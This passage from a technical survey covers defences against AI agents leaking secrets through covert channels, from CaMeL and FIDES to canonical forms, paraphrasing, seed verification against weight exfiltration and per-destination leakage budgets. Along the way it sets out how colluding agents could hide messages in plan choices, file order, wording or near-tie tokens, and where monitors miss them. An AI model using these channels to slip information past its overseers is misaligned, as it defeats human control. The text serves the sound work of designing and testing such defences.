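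*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final answer would work for all the data the agent might find. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for testing agents under attack, 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks are data-dependent, but so are about 43% of the tasks on the messaging service Slack and 44% of the banking tasks. Not all of the data involved is secret, but an agent whose actions could never depend on what it reads would have to give up all of these data-dependent tasks.

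A more practical requirement permits specific releases. Let φ(m) be the part of the secret that the agent may reveal. The requirement is then

P(Y = y | x, m) = P(Y = y | x, m′) whenever φ(m) = φ(m′)

Suppose an agent arranges the return of a medical device. The courier needs the customer's address but not the diagnosis. A tester would change only the diagnosis and check whether the agent's requests to the courier change. This test would also catch an agent that revealed the diagnosis through the way it formatted the address.

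Security researchers call a permitted release of secret information declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, cites earlier work that classifies rules for such releases by what information they cover, who may release it, where and when. Releases that each seem harmless can together reveal a secret. For example, ten yes-or-no answers can identify one price among 1,024. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes GAAP, a system that records disclosures across tasks, which would let an overseer take earlier answers into account.

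### CaMeL

Information-flow control tries to enforce such rules while the agent works. It attaches labels to data, passes them on to everything derived from that data, and checks them before anything leaves. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses this approach against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

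1. A privileged language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels each value with where the value came from and who may read it.
3. When the plan needs to extract something from untrusted text, such as a name from an email, a quarantined model does so. This model has no tools, and its answer becomes a labelled value that the privileged model never sees.
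4. Before each tool call, a short program inspects the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

In the ten-file example, the plan would fix the reading order before the assistant saw what was in the files, so the order couldn't depend on their contents unless the plan included branches that did. But the news of the takeover came from an earlier conversation. If the privileged model reads that conversation, it can write a plan that opens the contracts first.

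*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL against attacks on five models in a version of AgentDojo where several agents work together. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average, and 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. When each agent used CaMeL separately, the average fell to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another. A new version, multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately, stopped every attack in the test.

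This protection made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about who may receive which data, so their results measure how well it separates plans from untrusted text but not how well it keeps secrets.

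*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes several ways CaMeL can leak secrets. If a plan contacted a server once for each unit of a secret number, the server's log would reveal the number. Errors that occur only for certain secrets, and differences in running time, could also leak information. The paper suggests combining repeated calls into one request, handling errors and successes in the same way, and padding operations to their longest running time.

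*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a more basic problem with watching only one run. CaMeL correctly blocks a plan that sends an email to an outsider only if an account balance is high. But suppose a variable starts as "yes" and the plan changes it to "no" if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the plan skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret. The variable's value still reveals that the balance is high, and the plan can send it to anyone. To detect this leak, a monitor would have to consider what would have happened with a low balance.

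In their other example, whether CaMeL blocks a plan can depend on a secret, so the outcome reveals up to one bit of it. A single failure would matter little, but CaMeL's software automatically tries again and doesn't track what each failure reveals, so a plan could leak a long secret one bit at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed plans but shares CaMeL's problem with skipped branches.

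### FIDES

Costa and colleagues designed a system called FIDES, in which the agent can decide each step after seeing the results of the last. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either file is.

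A language model's output inherits the labels of everything the model has read, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it. One confidential email could therefore restrict everything the agent does afterwards. To avoid this, FIDES can store restricted data in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or ask a quarantined model a question about it. Before each call that sends data out, FIDES can check that every recipient is allowed to read the data. For actions with serious consequences, it can also require that no untrusted data influenced the choice.

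The designers could apply these rules to the ten-file example by treating each read as a message to the contractor. If the assistant had read the news of the takeover and the contractor wasn't on its list of readers, FIDES would block all ten reads. If the news stayed in a variable, the reads could go ahead, and the assistant couldn't base their order on something it hadn't seen. But FIDES labels users' messages as public by default, so someone would first have to mark the earlier conversation as confidential. If the designers treated reads as harmless because they change nothing, FIDES wouldn't check them.

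In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without checks, and none succeeded once the checks were on. The checks had a large effect on how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
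| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, the advantage was 16 points. FIDES did worse on travel tasks with GPT-4o because the rules allowed most of the tools anyway and the model often misused the variables. With o1, FIDES's success rate on travel tasks rose to 68%.

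We can learn more about attacks than about secrets from these results. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which a company couldn't do for attacks nobody had seen yet. The researchers also hid data in variables only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential.

FIDES's designers prove that it satisfies explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee than noninterference, which they consider too restrictive. They say noninterference would essentially forbid any tool call with public effects after one that might read secrets, much like Schneider's rule against sending after reading. For each sequence of steps the agent might take, let g be the sequence's effect on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if two starting states d₁ and d₂ differ only in secret data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also differ only in secret data.

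The leak in the ten-file example satisfies this requirement. If g is "read the contracts first, then the rest", it produces the same public log whatever the company decided. The secret influences which g the assistant carries out, but explicit secrecy does not cover that choice. Costa and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover information revealed by the order of tool calls. Their model also leaves out timing and the length of network packets.

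FIDES can also restrict a quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A rule may then let the agent act on the answer because it carries so little information. This is a sensible defence against planted instructions, which don't fit into one bit, but a one-bit answer can still carry the takeover secret. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether such an answer is a harmless release or a leak in any given run. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their tests.

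### Proofs, plans and spreading labels

Garby and colleagues prove that LLMbda, their small programming language for agents, satisfies a form of probabilistic noninterference. The proof, which the proof assistant Lean has checked, covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. To handle skipped branches, LLMbda stops any run that would change public data because of a secret. In the earlier example, it would stop the run with the low balance when the plan is about to change "yes" to "no". This is a stricter rule of the kind Schneider described, and a monitor can enforce it while watching a single run.

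Stopping a run can still reveal something, so the guarantee makes an exception for runs that never finish. Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between the visible results with two different secrets is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If the agent always finishes with one secret and fails to finish 10% of the time with the other, the distance is at most 0.05. The theorem compares final results and conversations, so it doesn't cover how long a run takes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

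CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines a CaMeL plan before the agent runs any of it. It translates the plan into a diagram of possible steps and checks every path against rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". This avoids starting a plan that a check would later block, and the privileged model can use the reported violation to repair the plan. But these rules cover what may happen along a plan's paths, and checking them doesn't compare what a receiver would see under two different secrets, as noninterference requires.

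*Flowsh* (2026) applies similar labels in a shell, a program that runs the commands an agent types. It discusses robust declassification, a policy that allows data to reach unauthorised readers only if an attacker could not have influenced the decision to send it. This policy would not stop an assistant from revealing the takeover through a habit of its own, because no attacker is involved.

Labels spread in all of these systems. Once an assistant has read something confidential, everything it writes may need the same restrictions, and it can use fewer and fewer tools. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated multi-agent systems that differed in size, connections and members. Better design reduced the loss of usefulness but could not fully prevent it, so they conclude that such systems also need ways to remove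 labels.

In Agent libOS, each approval to release information works once and applies only to a particular sender, recipient and message, and to the exact versions of the data the message is based on. According to its documentation, these limits do not establish noninterference, and the system cannot control what the recipient does with the message after delivery.

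## Oversight designs that remove or limit the choice

Information-flow control restricts which data an agent's behaviour may depend on. An overseer can also remove the choice among equivalent actions, so that a secret can't affect which one the agent takes. US regulators did this in the 1990s, after companies bidding for radio licences put messages in the last digits of their bids.

### The last three digits of a bid

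The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells licences to use parts of the radio spectrum. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studies an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 1,479 licences in 493 local markets. Companies could bid on many licences in each round. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Bidding stayed open on all licences until a round passed without a new bid.

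Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so a company could choose the last three digits at a cost of at most $999. Three digits can carry about 10 bits, which is enough to identify one of 493 markets (about 8.9 bits).

The companies USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. McLeod had held the highest bid for Waterloo, Iowa, since round 24, at $287,000. In round 59 USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo. The last three digits linked this bid to Rochester, and McLeod had to offer $345,000 to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's Iowa markets and won Rochester in the same round.

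The FCC required only that a bid exceed a minimum, so a bid ending in 378 was as valid as one ending in 000. The digits were on the public record.

Judging each bid by its digits would have been difficult. NorthCoast, for example, ended many of its bids in 011 as a signature, but those digits could also have stood for market number 11. Cramton and Schwartz used a program to search 23,157 bids for signs of retaliation, checked 559 candidates by hand and confirmed 37 episodes. They call their evidence circumstantial and make no claims about what the bidders intended.

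Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population. In two of the three groups of licences, they paid 31% less than other bidders ($3.06 per resident against $4.41), after adjustment for differences between markets. (Cramton and Schwartz put the difference at 36%, apparently measured against the midpoint of the two prices, and at about 25% in their conclusion.) The six companies may have differed from the others in other ways, so this doesn't prove that signalling lowered the prices. The licences that companies won directly after a signal were not much cheaper than expected, with an estimated loss of $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the threat of retaliation discouraged competition elsewhere.

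The FCC responded with click-box bidding, in which a company chooses only how many set increments to add to the current price. Companies could no longer send messages in the last digits of their bids. A choice among nine increments, for example, can carry at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

With set bid increments, companies could still retaliate by bidding on a rival's licence, and the rival could often work out the reason without coded digits. In the auction that Cramton and Schwartz studied, retaliation with coded digits won the desired licence in 12 of 23 episodes, and retaliation without them won it in 7 of 14. These samples are small, but they show no sign that the code made retaliation more effective. The new rule also took away a way for honest bidders to avoid ties. Many bids had ended in 1, probably to beat a rival's round number by a dollar. With set increments, ties are more likely,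 and the auctioneer needs a rule for breaking them.

### Recording every action

An overseer who logs an agent's actions as well as their results can search for signals later, as Cramton and Schwartz did. But the log doesn't stop the receiver from reading the signal in the meantime.

Tailor measured how much messages between language models leak about a hidden value. A program tried to guess the value from the messages. Its decoder advantage is its success rate minus the success rate of always guessing the most common value. The advantage was 0.315 both when the models exchanged messages freely and when an auditor only kept records. Logging takes few resources and preserves evidence, but an overseer who wants to reduce the leak has to change what the receiver sees.

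### One permitted form

A canonical form is a single version that replaces all equivalent versions of an action or message. In the ten-file example, the assistant could give its list of files to a separate program that always reads them in alphabetical order. The assistant could still write the list in 3,628,800 different orders, but the contractor would see only one. This reduces the capacity of the order from 21.8 bits to log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

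Sorting works even if the assistant and the contractor share a secret key. Chen and Gündüz's scheme can defeat every detector that uses only states and actions, but it needs at least two actions that the receiver can tell apart, and sorting leaves only one.

The program has to sort the requests before they reach the server, because sorting the overseer's copy of the log afterwards would not change what the contractor sees. The sorting rule must not depend on the secret, as it might if the program read the most recently edited files first. If the assistant may skip files it considers irrelevant, it can choose among 1,023 sets of at least one file, so it can still send almost 10 bits. Requiring it to read all ten files prevents this, but the timing of the reads could still carry information unless the program releases them at a fixed pace.

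This design prevents the assistant from using what it learns from one file to decide which to read next. That hardly matters when it must read all ten files anyway, but it would be a serious handicap in a search through hundreds of documents.

Canonical forms also suit structured messages. A message with three labelled fields can list them in six orders, so the choice of order can carry up to 2.6 bits. Fixing the order removes this channel. In one of Tailor's examples, the checker also replaces the action name "notify" with "report". This is safe only if the two names mean the same thing. If "notify" also alerts a colleague, the replacement changes what the agent does. Someone therefore has to decide which actions are equivalent, and a mistake either leaves a channel open or breaks the task.

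Metere applies the same idea to everything an agent sends out. The monitor removes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones, and sorts labelled fields. It also sorts each batch of pictures by a fingerprint calculated from each picture's contents. The order of four pictures could otherwise carry log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. After sorting, the order depends only on the pictures, so it adds no information.

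Brightness is harder to standardise, because making all pictures equally bright would ruin them. The monitor rounds each picture's average brightness to one of eight levels, which limits this channel to 3 bits per picture. In Metere's tests, a sender who used only one bit per picture could still communicate, even when the monitor allowed just two levels.

### Rewriting the text

Ordinary prose has no obvious canonical form, so some designs have a second model paraphrase whatever the agent writes. Write A for the agent's text, T(A) for the paraphrase and g(A) for the meaning. If the paraphrase is faithful, a reader can recover the meaning from it, and therefore

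I(M; T(A)) ≥ I(M; g(A))

Suppose the weather and a staff shortage both contributed to a late delivery, and an agent can truthfully explain the delay by mentioning either one. Its choice can carry one bit, and every faithful paraphrase of the explanation preserves that bit.

If the paraphrase depends only on the message's meaning and on randomness unrelated to the message, the two sides are equal and all signals in wording and layout disappear. Language models don't guarantee this, because a different wording of the same meaning may lead to a different paraphrase.

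Anwar and colleagues found that signals carried by a text's meaning survive paraphrasing. When they used a more aggressive paraphraser on summaries of people's finances and jobs, it made the language vaguer and dropped details such as high expenses. These changes made a model reading the summaries more likely to accept the people described. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), a study of covert communication between frontier agents, rewriting reduced how much information the receiver recovered but didn't end the communication, and it altered some facts.

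In Tailor's comparison, paraphrasing lowered the decoder advantage from 0.315 to 0.241, and the share of tasks completed exactly fell from 62.5% to 59.7%. Requiring a fixed format lowered the advantage to 0.000, with 83.3% of tasks completed exactly. A fixed format therefore seems better wherever the task allows one.

Metere's monitor can rewrite messages in two ways. The first uses fixed rules, such as replacing synonyms with a standard word. It removed all the information from four test channels based on word choice and grammar, but Metere also designed those channels, so the result shows that the rules handle the variations they were designed for. The second uses a language model and should remove more, but Metere didn't measure it because its output varies from run to run. If that model is unavailable, the monitor sends the original text unchanged, which keeps messages flowing but reopens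 the channel.

### Rules for ties

When several actions are equally good, the overseer can require a fixed rule, such as taking the shortest plan and breaking ties alphabetically. If variety is useful, for instance to spread orders among equally good suppliers, the overseer can instead require the choice to follow public random numbers.

Suppose the agent has K options in a numbered list, and a public source then announces a random number R. The agent must take the option that R selects. The choice Z is then fixed by the list and R, so

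I(M; Z | list, R) = 0

With this design, anyone can repeat the calculation and check the result, whereas in the schemes with a secret coin, an outsider couldn't tell whether the agent had followed the coin or used it to hide a message.

The agent must not control which random number applies. If it could wait and pick any of eight successive numbers, its choice could carry up to 3 bits of information. Tailor prevents this by tying each message to a scheduled number and to the messages before it.

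The list of options also needs protection from the agent. An agent that compiles its own list can leave out the options it doesn't want, and if it submits only one plan, there is nothing to choose between at random. The overseer therefore needs an independent way to list the valid options, which is easy for the order of ten files but hard for an open-ended project. A tie-breaking rule also ignores any difference between options that the list doesn't record, such as one supplier's habit of delivering late.

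### Checking the random numbers

The software that draws tokens from a language model's probabilities usually generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Someone who controls this software can make it pick other plausible tokens and so put a message into an ordinary answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a check against an attacker who uses this method to steal the model's weights:

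1. The service logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server selects some of the answers at random and feeds each one, with its prompt, to the same model.
3. The trusted server uses the seed to work out which token the software should have drawn at each position.
4. It flags tokens that would be very unlikely with that seed.

The trusted server already has the whole answer, so it can process all positions at once. This is faster than generating the answer one token at a time.

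A server may add the same numbers in a different order when it is handling more requests, which slightly changes the rounding errors. This can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, so two runs can differ without any tampering. If computers always did arithmetic the same way, any difference would be evidence of tampering. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens were uncertain because of these rounding errors, and an attacker can hide a message in those tokens.

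If 2% of positions are uncertain and each allows two tokens, the attacker can send at most about 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token. This simplified estimate assumes, among other things, that uncertain positions occur independently and that the receiver doesn't know the seed. At this rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 400 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 12,800.

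For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that their check reduces the information an attacker can extract by more than 99.5%. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false alarm rate once as 0.01 and once as 0.01%, so the correct figure is unclear. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest that the service settle near ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, so that an attacker could extract even less.

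They left open how to combine weak evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this. Across four models, between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one token that differed from the replay, so an alarm at every difference would be useless. Their monitor looks at how close the tie was, because rounding rarely explains a difference when one token was clearly ahead. In a simplified version, it starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

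1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. If 10% of harmless answers are suspicious, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow on harmless traffic. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. A harmless server has at most a 1% chance of triggering it, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts and software stay like those used to estimate q.

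This monitor caught every simulated attack by a sender who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A sender who knew the seed could restrict the message to near ties. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught such a sender at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught one within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the average length in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slowing a leak this much may protect the model's weights but not a small secret.

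Seed verification also can't detect a leak through the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to opening the contracts first whenever the company has accepted the takeover offer. The software draws from these probabilities correctly, so the replay matches. Rinberg and colleagues exclude attacks in which the leak is the model's intended behaviour, and they assume that the attacker can't use timing or other side channels. Their check does cover the program that draws the tokens, which a penalty on the model's probabilities would miss.

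### Cutting off the receiver

An overseer can instead let the agent choose but hide the choice from the receiver. The FCC later tried this too. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* describes anonymous bidding and other rules that made bidders' actions less visible during an auction. Economic theory suggests that such rules make this kind of collusion harder, because a company can't easily respond to a threat if it doesn't know who made it. But honest bidders also lose information about who else wants a licence.

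In the ten-file example, the company could copy all ten files to its own computer every night and have the assistant read the copies. The contractor's log would then show the same nightly copy whatever the assistant did. This protects against orders, habits and secret codes, and the overseer does not need to understand any of them.

The copies take up storage and may be out of date by the afternoon. Copying is also impractical when there are too many files or the agent needs live information. The company can't cut off receivers who need the agent's messages, such as a customer, a supplier or another agent working on the same task.

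### Admission by a verifier

Tailor's protocol deals with agents that have to communicate with one another, and combines several of these methods. Each message passes through the following steps:

1. The agent reduces what it wants to communicate to a small structured object with permitted fields and values.
2. Fixed software turns this object into a message, using public random numbers where a choice remains.
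3. The agent's system attaches a cryptographic proof, or a certificate from secure hardware, that the message really follows from the stated inputs.
4. A verifier checks the version of the rules, the random numbers, the link to earlier messages, the object, the format and the proof.

If any check fails, the verifier rejects the message before it can affect what the other agents do.

Tailor proves an upper limit on how much the accepted messages can reveal. Let T be all the accepted messages, A the information the agents are allowed to share, and R the public random numbers. Zₜ is the structured object behind message t, and Cₜ stands for A, R and the messages accepted before it. Then

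I(M; T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(M; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σ ρₜ

The first sum is the leakage through the structured objects, which Tailor calls latent leakage. The second is an allowance the operator declares for channels the verifier doesn't fully control, such as timing and effects on the environment.

The limit comes from adding up what each message reveals beyond the earlier ones. A message depends on A, R, Zₜ and any choice the checks leave open, so given A and R, it can't reveal more than Zₜ and that choice together. The proof assumes that the choice adds at most ρₜ.

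The guarantee depends on that assumption. Suppose an operator declares 0.05 bits per message for timing and the objects reveal nothing. The certified limit for 100 messages is then 5 bits. If timing actually carries 1 bit per message, the messages can reveal 100 bits. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption is false, so the certified limit doesn't hold. Rejections also need an allowance if the receiver can notice them, since an agent could signal by deliberately submitting an invalid message.

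### Why free plans leave log₂ K bits

As mentioned earlier, two colluding agents can communicate by choosing between valid plans. Tailor gives a lower limit on how much this choice can carry, and the definition of mutual information gives the exact amount independently. (The letter K stands for the number of plans here, because M is already the secret.)

Suppose the verifier accepts any of K plans, the secret M has K equally likely values, and two colluding agents have matched each value to a plan. The sender picks the plan Z that stands for the secret. If the receiver can always tell which plan it was, no uncertainty about the secret remains, and

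I(M; Z) = H(M) − H(M | Z) = log₂ K − 0 = log₂ K

The entropy of the choice of plan is at most log₂ K, so the choice can't carry more than log₂ K bits, and the result is exactly log₂ K. Tailor's paper gives the lower limit as strictly greater than log₂ K, which can't be right when the choice of plan is the only channel.

With four plans, the choice of plan conveys 2 bits if the receiver always reads it correctly, but only about 1.37 bits if the receiver misreads it 10% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the wrong plans. An honest agent with four valid plans need not leak anything, but the verifier alone can't rule out a leak. If a fixed rule or a public random number selects the plan, the agent has no choice to make, and Z no longer depends on M.

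### What the protocol achieved in tests

In the strictest tests, the decoder advantage was 0.0000 and the estimated mutual information was at most 0.0636 bits. Utility, a score for how well the agents did their task, stayed at or above 0.886.

These tests used deterministic controls instead of ordinary language models, so they mainly show that the verifier followed its rules. Tailor's fixed-format comparison also had a decoder advantage of 0.000 without any proofs, so this measure gives no evidence that the proofs reduced leakage further. The small positive estimate of mutual information may come from the limited sample size, which tends to inflate such estimates, or from a dependence that the decoder failed to use.

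Tests with small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave weaker results. The table shows five of the six kinds of task:

| Task | Decoder advantage | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.024 | 92.0% |
| Group decisions | 0.036 | 98.2% |
| Tool use | 0.131 | 60.1% |
| Planning | 0.345 | 67.0% |
| Negotiation | 0.345 | 84.2% |

If the hidden value were the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, an advantage of 0.345 would mean the decoder was right 84.5% of the time. Tailor attributes the weaker results to the larger number of valid choices in these tasks, which fits the lower limit.

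Tailor also trained an attacker to search for better codes. The attacker's highest decoder advantage was 0.05, but its worst-case leakage was 2.585 bits, or log₂ 6. That is enough information for a decoder to identify one of six equally likely values every time, an advantage of 0.83 over guessing. The two figures therefore can't both describe what the same decoder recovered, and the worst-case leakage is the safer basis for a budget.

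Full proofs caused a median delay of 27.53 seconds per message. This may be acceptable for a report that agents prepare overnight but not for a conversation. When only about one message in six had a proof, the median delay for the others was 0.327 milliseconds. The verifier still applied its other checks to those messages, but an agent that knows which messages need no proof has more freedom in them.

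Random audits can recover some of the assurance. If a fraction f of the accepted records is invalid and an auditor checks m of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If 1% of actions are invalid, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one invalid action. Such an audit can detect rule violations but not a message hidden in a choice that the rules allow.

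### Measuring what remains

Metere tests a monitor by trying to get messages past it. A program hides random bits X in ordinary text, pictures or sound. The monitor processes the result, and a matching decoder then guesses the bits as Y. The residual capacity is the mutual information I(X; Y), estimated from many trials and corrected for small-sample bias. With 1,000 transmitted bits, the correction is about 0.0007 bits.

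Mutual information is better than the decoder's accuracy for confirming that a channel is closed. If the monitor destroys a message completely, the decoder will usually be right slightly more or less than half the time by luck, so a capacity calculated from its accuracy would be slightly above zero even though the channel is closed.

By default, the monitor makes only changes that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice. This setting reduced the capacity of the text channels by an average of 60.2%. It flagged messages in the other text channels but let them through. Switching on every measure reduced capacity by 100%, including for a timing channel. Metere ran 20 trials for each combination of text channel and setting.

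A measured capacity of zero means one particular decoder recovered nothing, so Gray's objection to Hu's figures for fuzzy time applies here too. Metere tested 15 methods of hiding information and invites others to add more. Metere works for Enclawed, whose product includes the monitor, and so has a commercial interest in the results. Independent researchers could reduce both concerns by testing the monitor with methods Metere didn't choose.

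### A budget for each destination

Some capacity for hidden information usually remains, so Metere's monitor gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits, which refills at a set number of bits per second. The monitor estimates how many hidden bits each outgoing message could contain and subtracts them from the allowance. For a block of encoded data with n characters, for example, it can subtract up to 6n bits. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

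These estimates are deliberately high, so harmless attachments may use up the budget. But the monitor can count only what its scanner detects. If the scanner doesn't check the order in which an assistant reads files, information carried by that order doesn't count against the budget. A receiver who controls several destinations also gets several budgets.

Metere doesn't recommend a rate. Older US government guidance, in the Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers (the "Orange Book"), considered covert channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. The following times show what this rate would mean for different secrets:

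| Secret | Size | Time at one bit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company accepted the offer | 1 bit | 1 second |
| Four-digit code | 13.3 bits | 13 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| One-megabyte file | 8 million bits | 93 days |

A limit of one bit per second may be reasonable for large files, but it gives almost no protection to a key. To keep a 256-bit key from leaking completely within a year, the overseer would have to allow less than one bit every 34 hours.

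Limiting the total bits that can leak during a secret's lifetime is more useful than limiting only the rate. Suppose the company replaces a 256-bit key every week and allows half a bit per hour. At most 84 bits can leak before the key expires, and an attacker would still have to guess the other 172. The account of unused bits must also start nearly empty and have a low maximum. If 300 bits can build up during a quiet period, the agent can send the whole key at once without exceeding the budget.

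No budget of this kind protects the takeover secret. Metere acknowledges that an agent can always reveal one bit by sending a message or staying silent. To prevent that, the overseer has to fix whether and when the agent sends anything, keep the secret from the agent, or keep the receiver from seeing whether the agent sent a message.

### The designs compared

The costs in this table are the main ones for an overseer who uses each design on its own.

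| Design | What it closes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging actions | Nothing by itself | Every signal, but with evidence | Storage and access rules |
| Canonical forms | Order, spelling and layout | Choice of content, timing | Less freedom to adapt |
| Paraphrasing | Some signals in wording | Signals in meaning | Lost or altered facts |
| Fixed rules or public randomness for ties | Choice among listed options | Choice of what to list | Ignores differences not on the list |
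| Seed verification | Most tampering with token choice | Near ties, the model's own habits | A trusted second server |
| Cutting off the receiver | Every signal through that view | Other views, necessary messages | Copies, delays, less openness |
| Tailor's verifier | Unapproved formats and unproved messages | Free choice of plan, declared channels | About 27.5 seconds per message with full proofs |
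| Budget per destination | Large leaks that the scanner recognises | Small secrets, unrecognised signals | Delays to some harmless messages |
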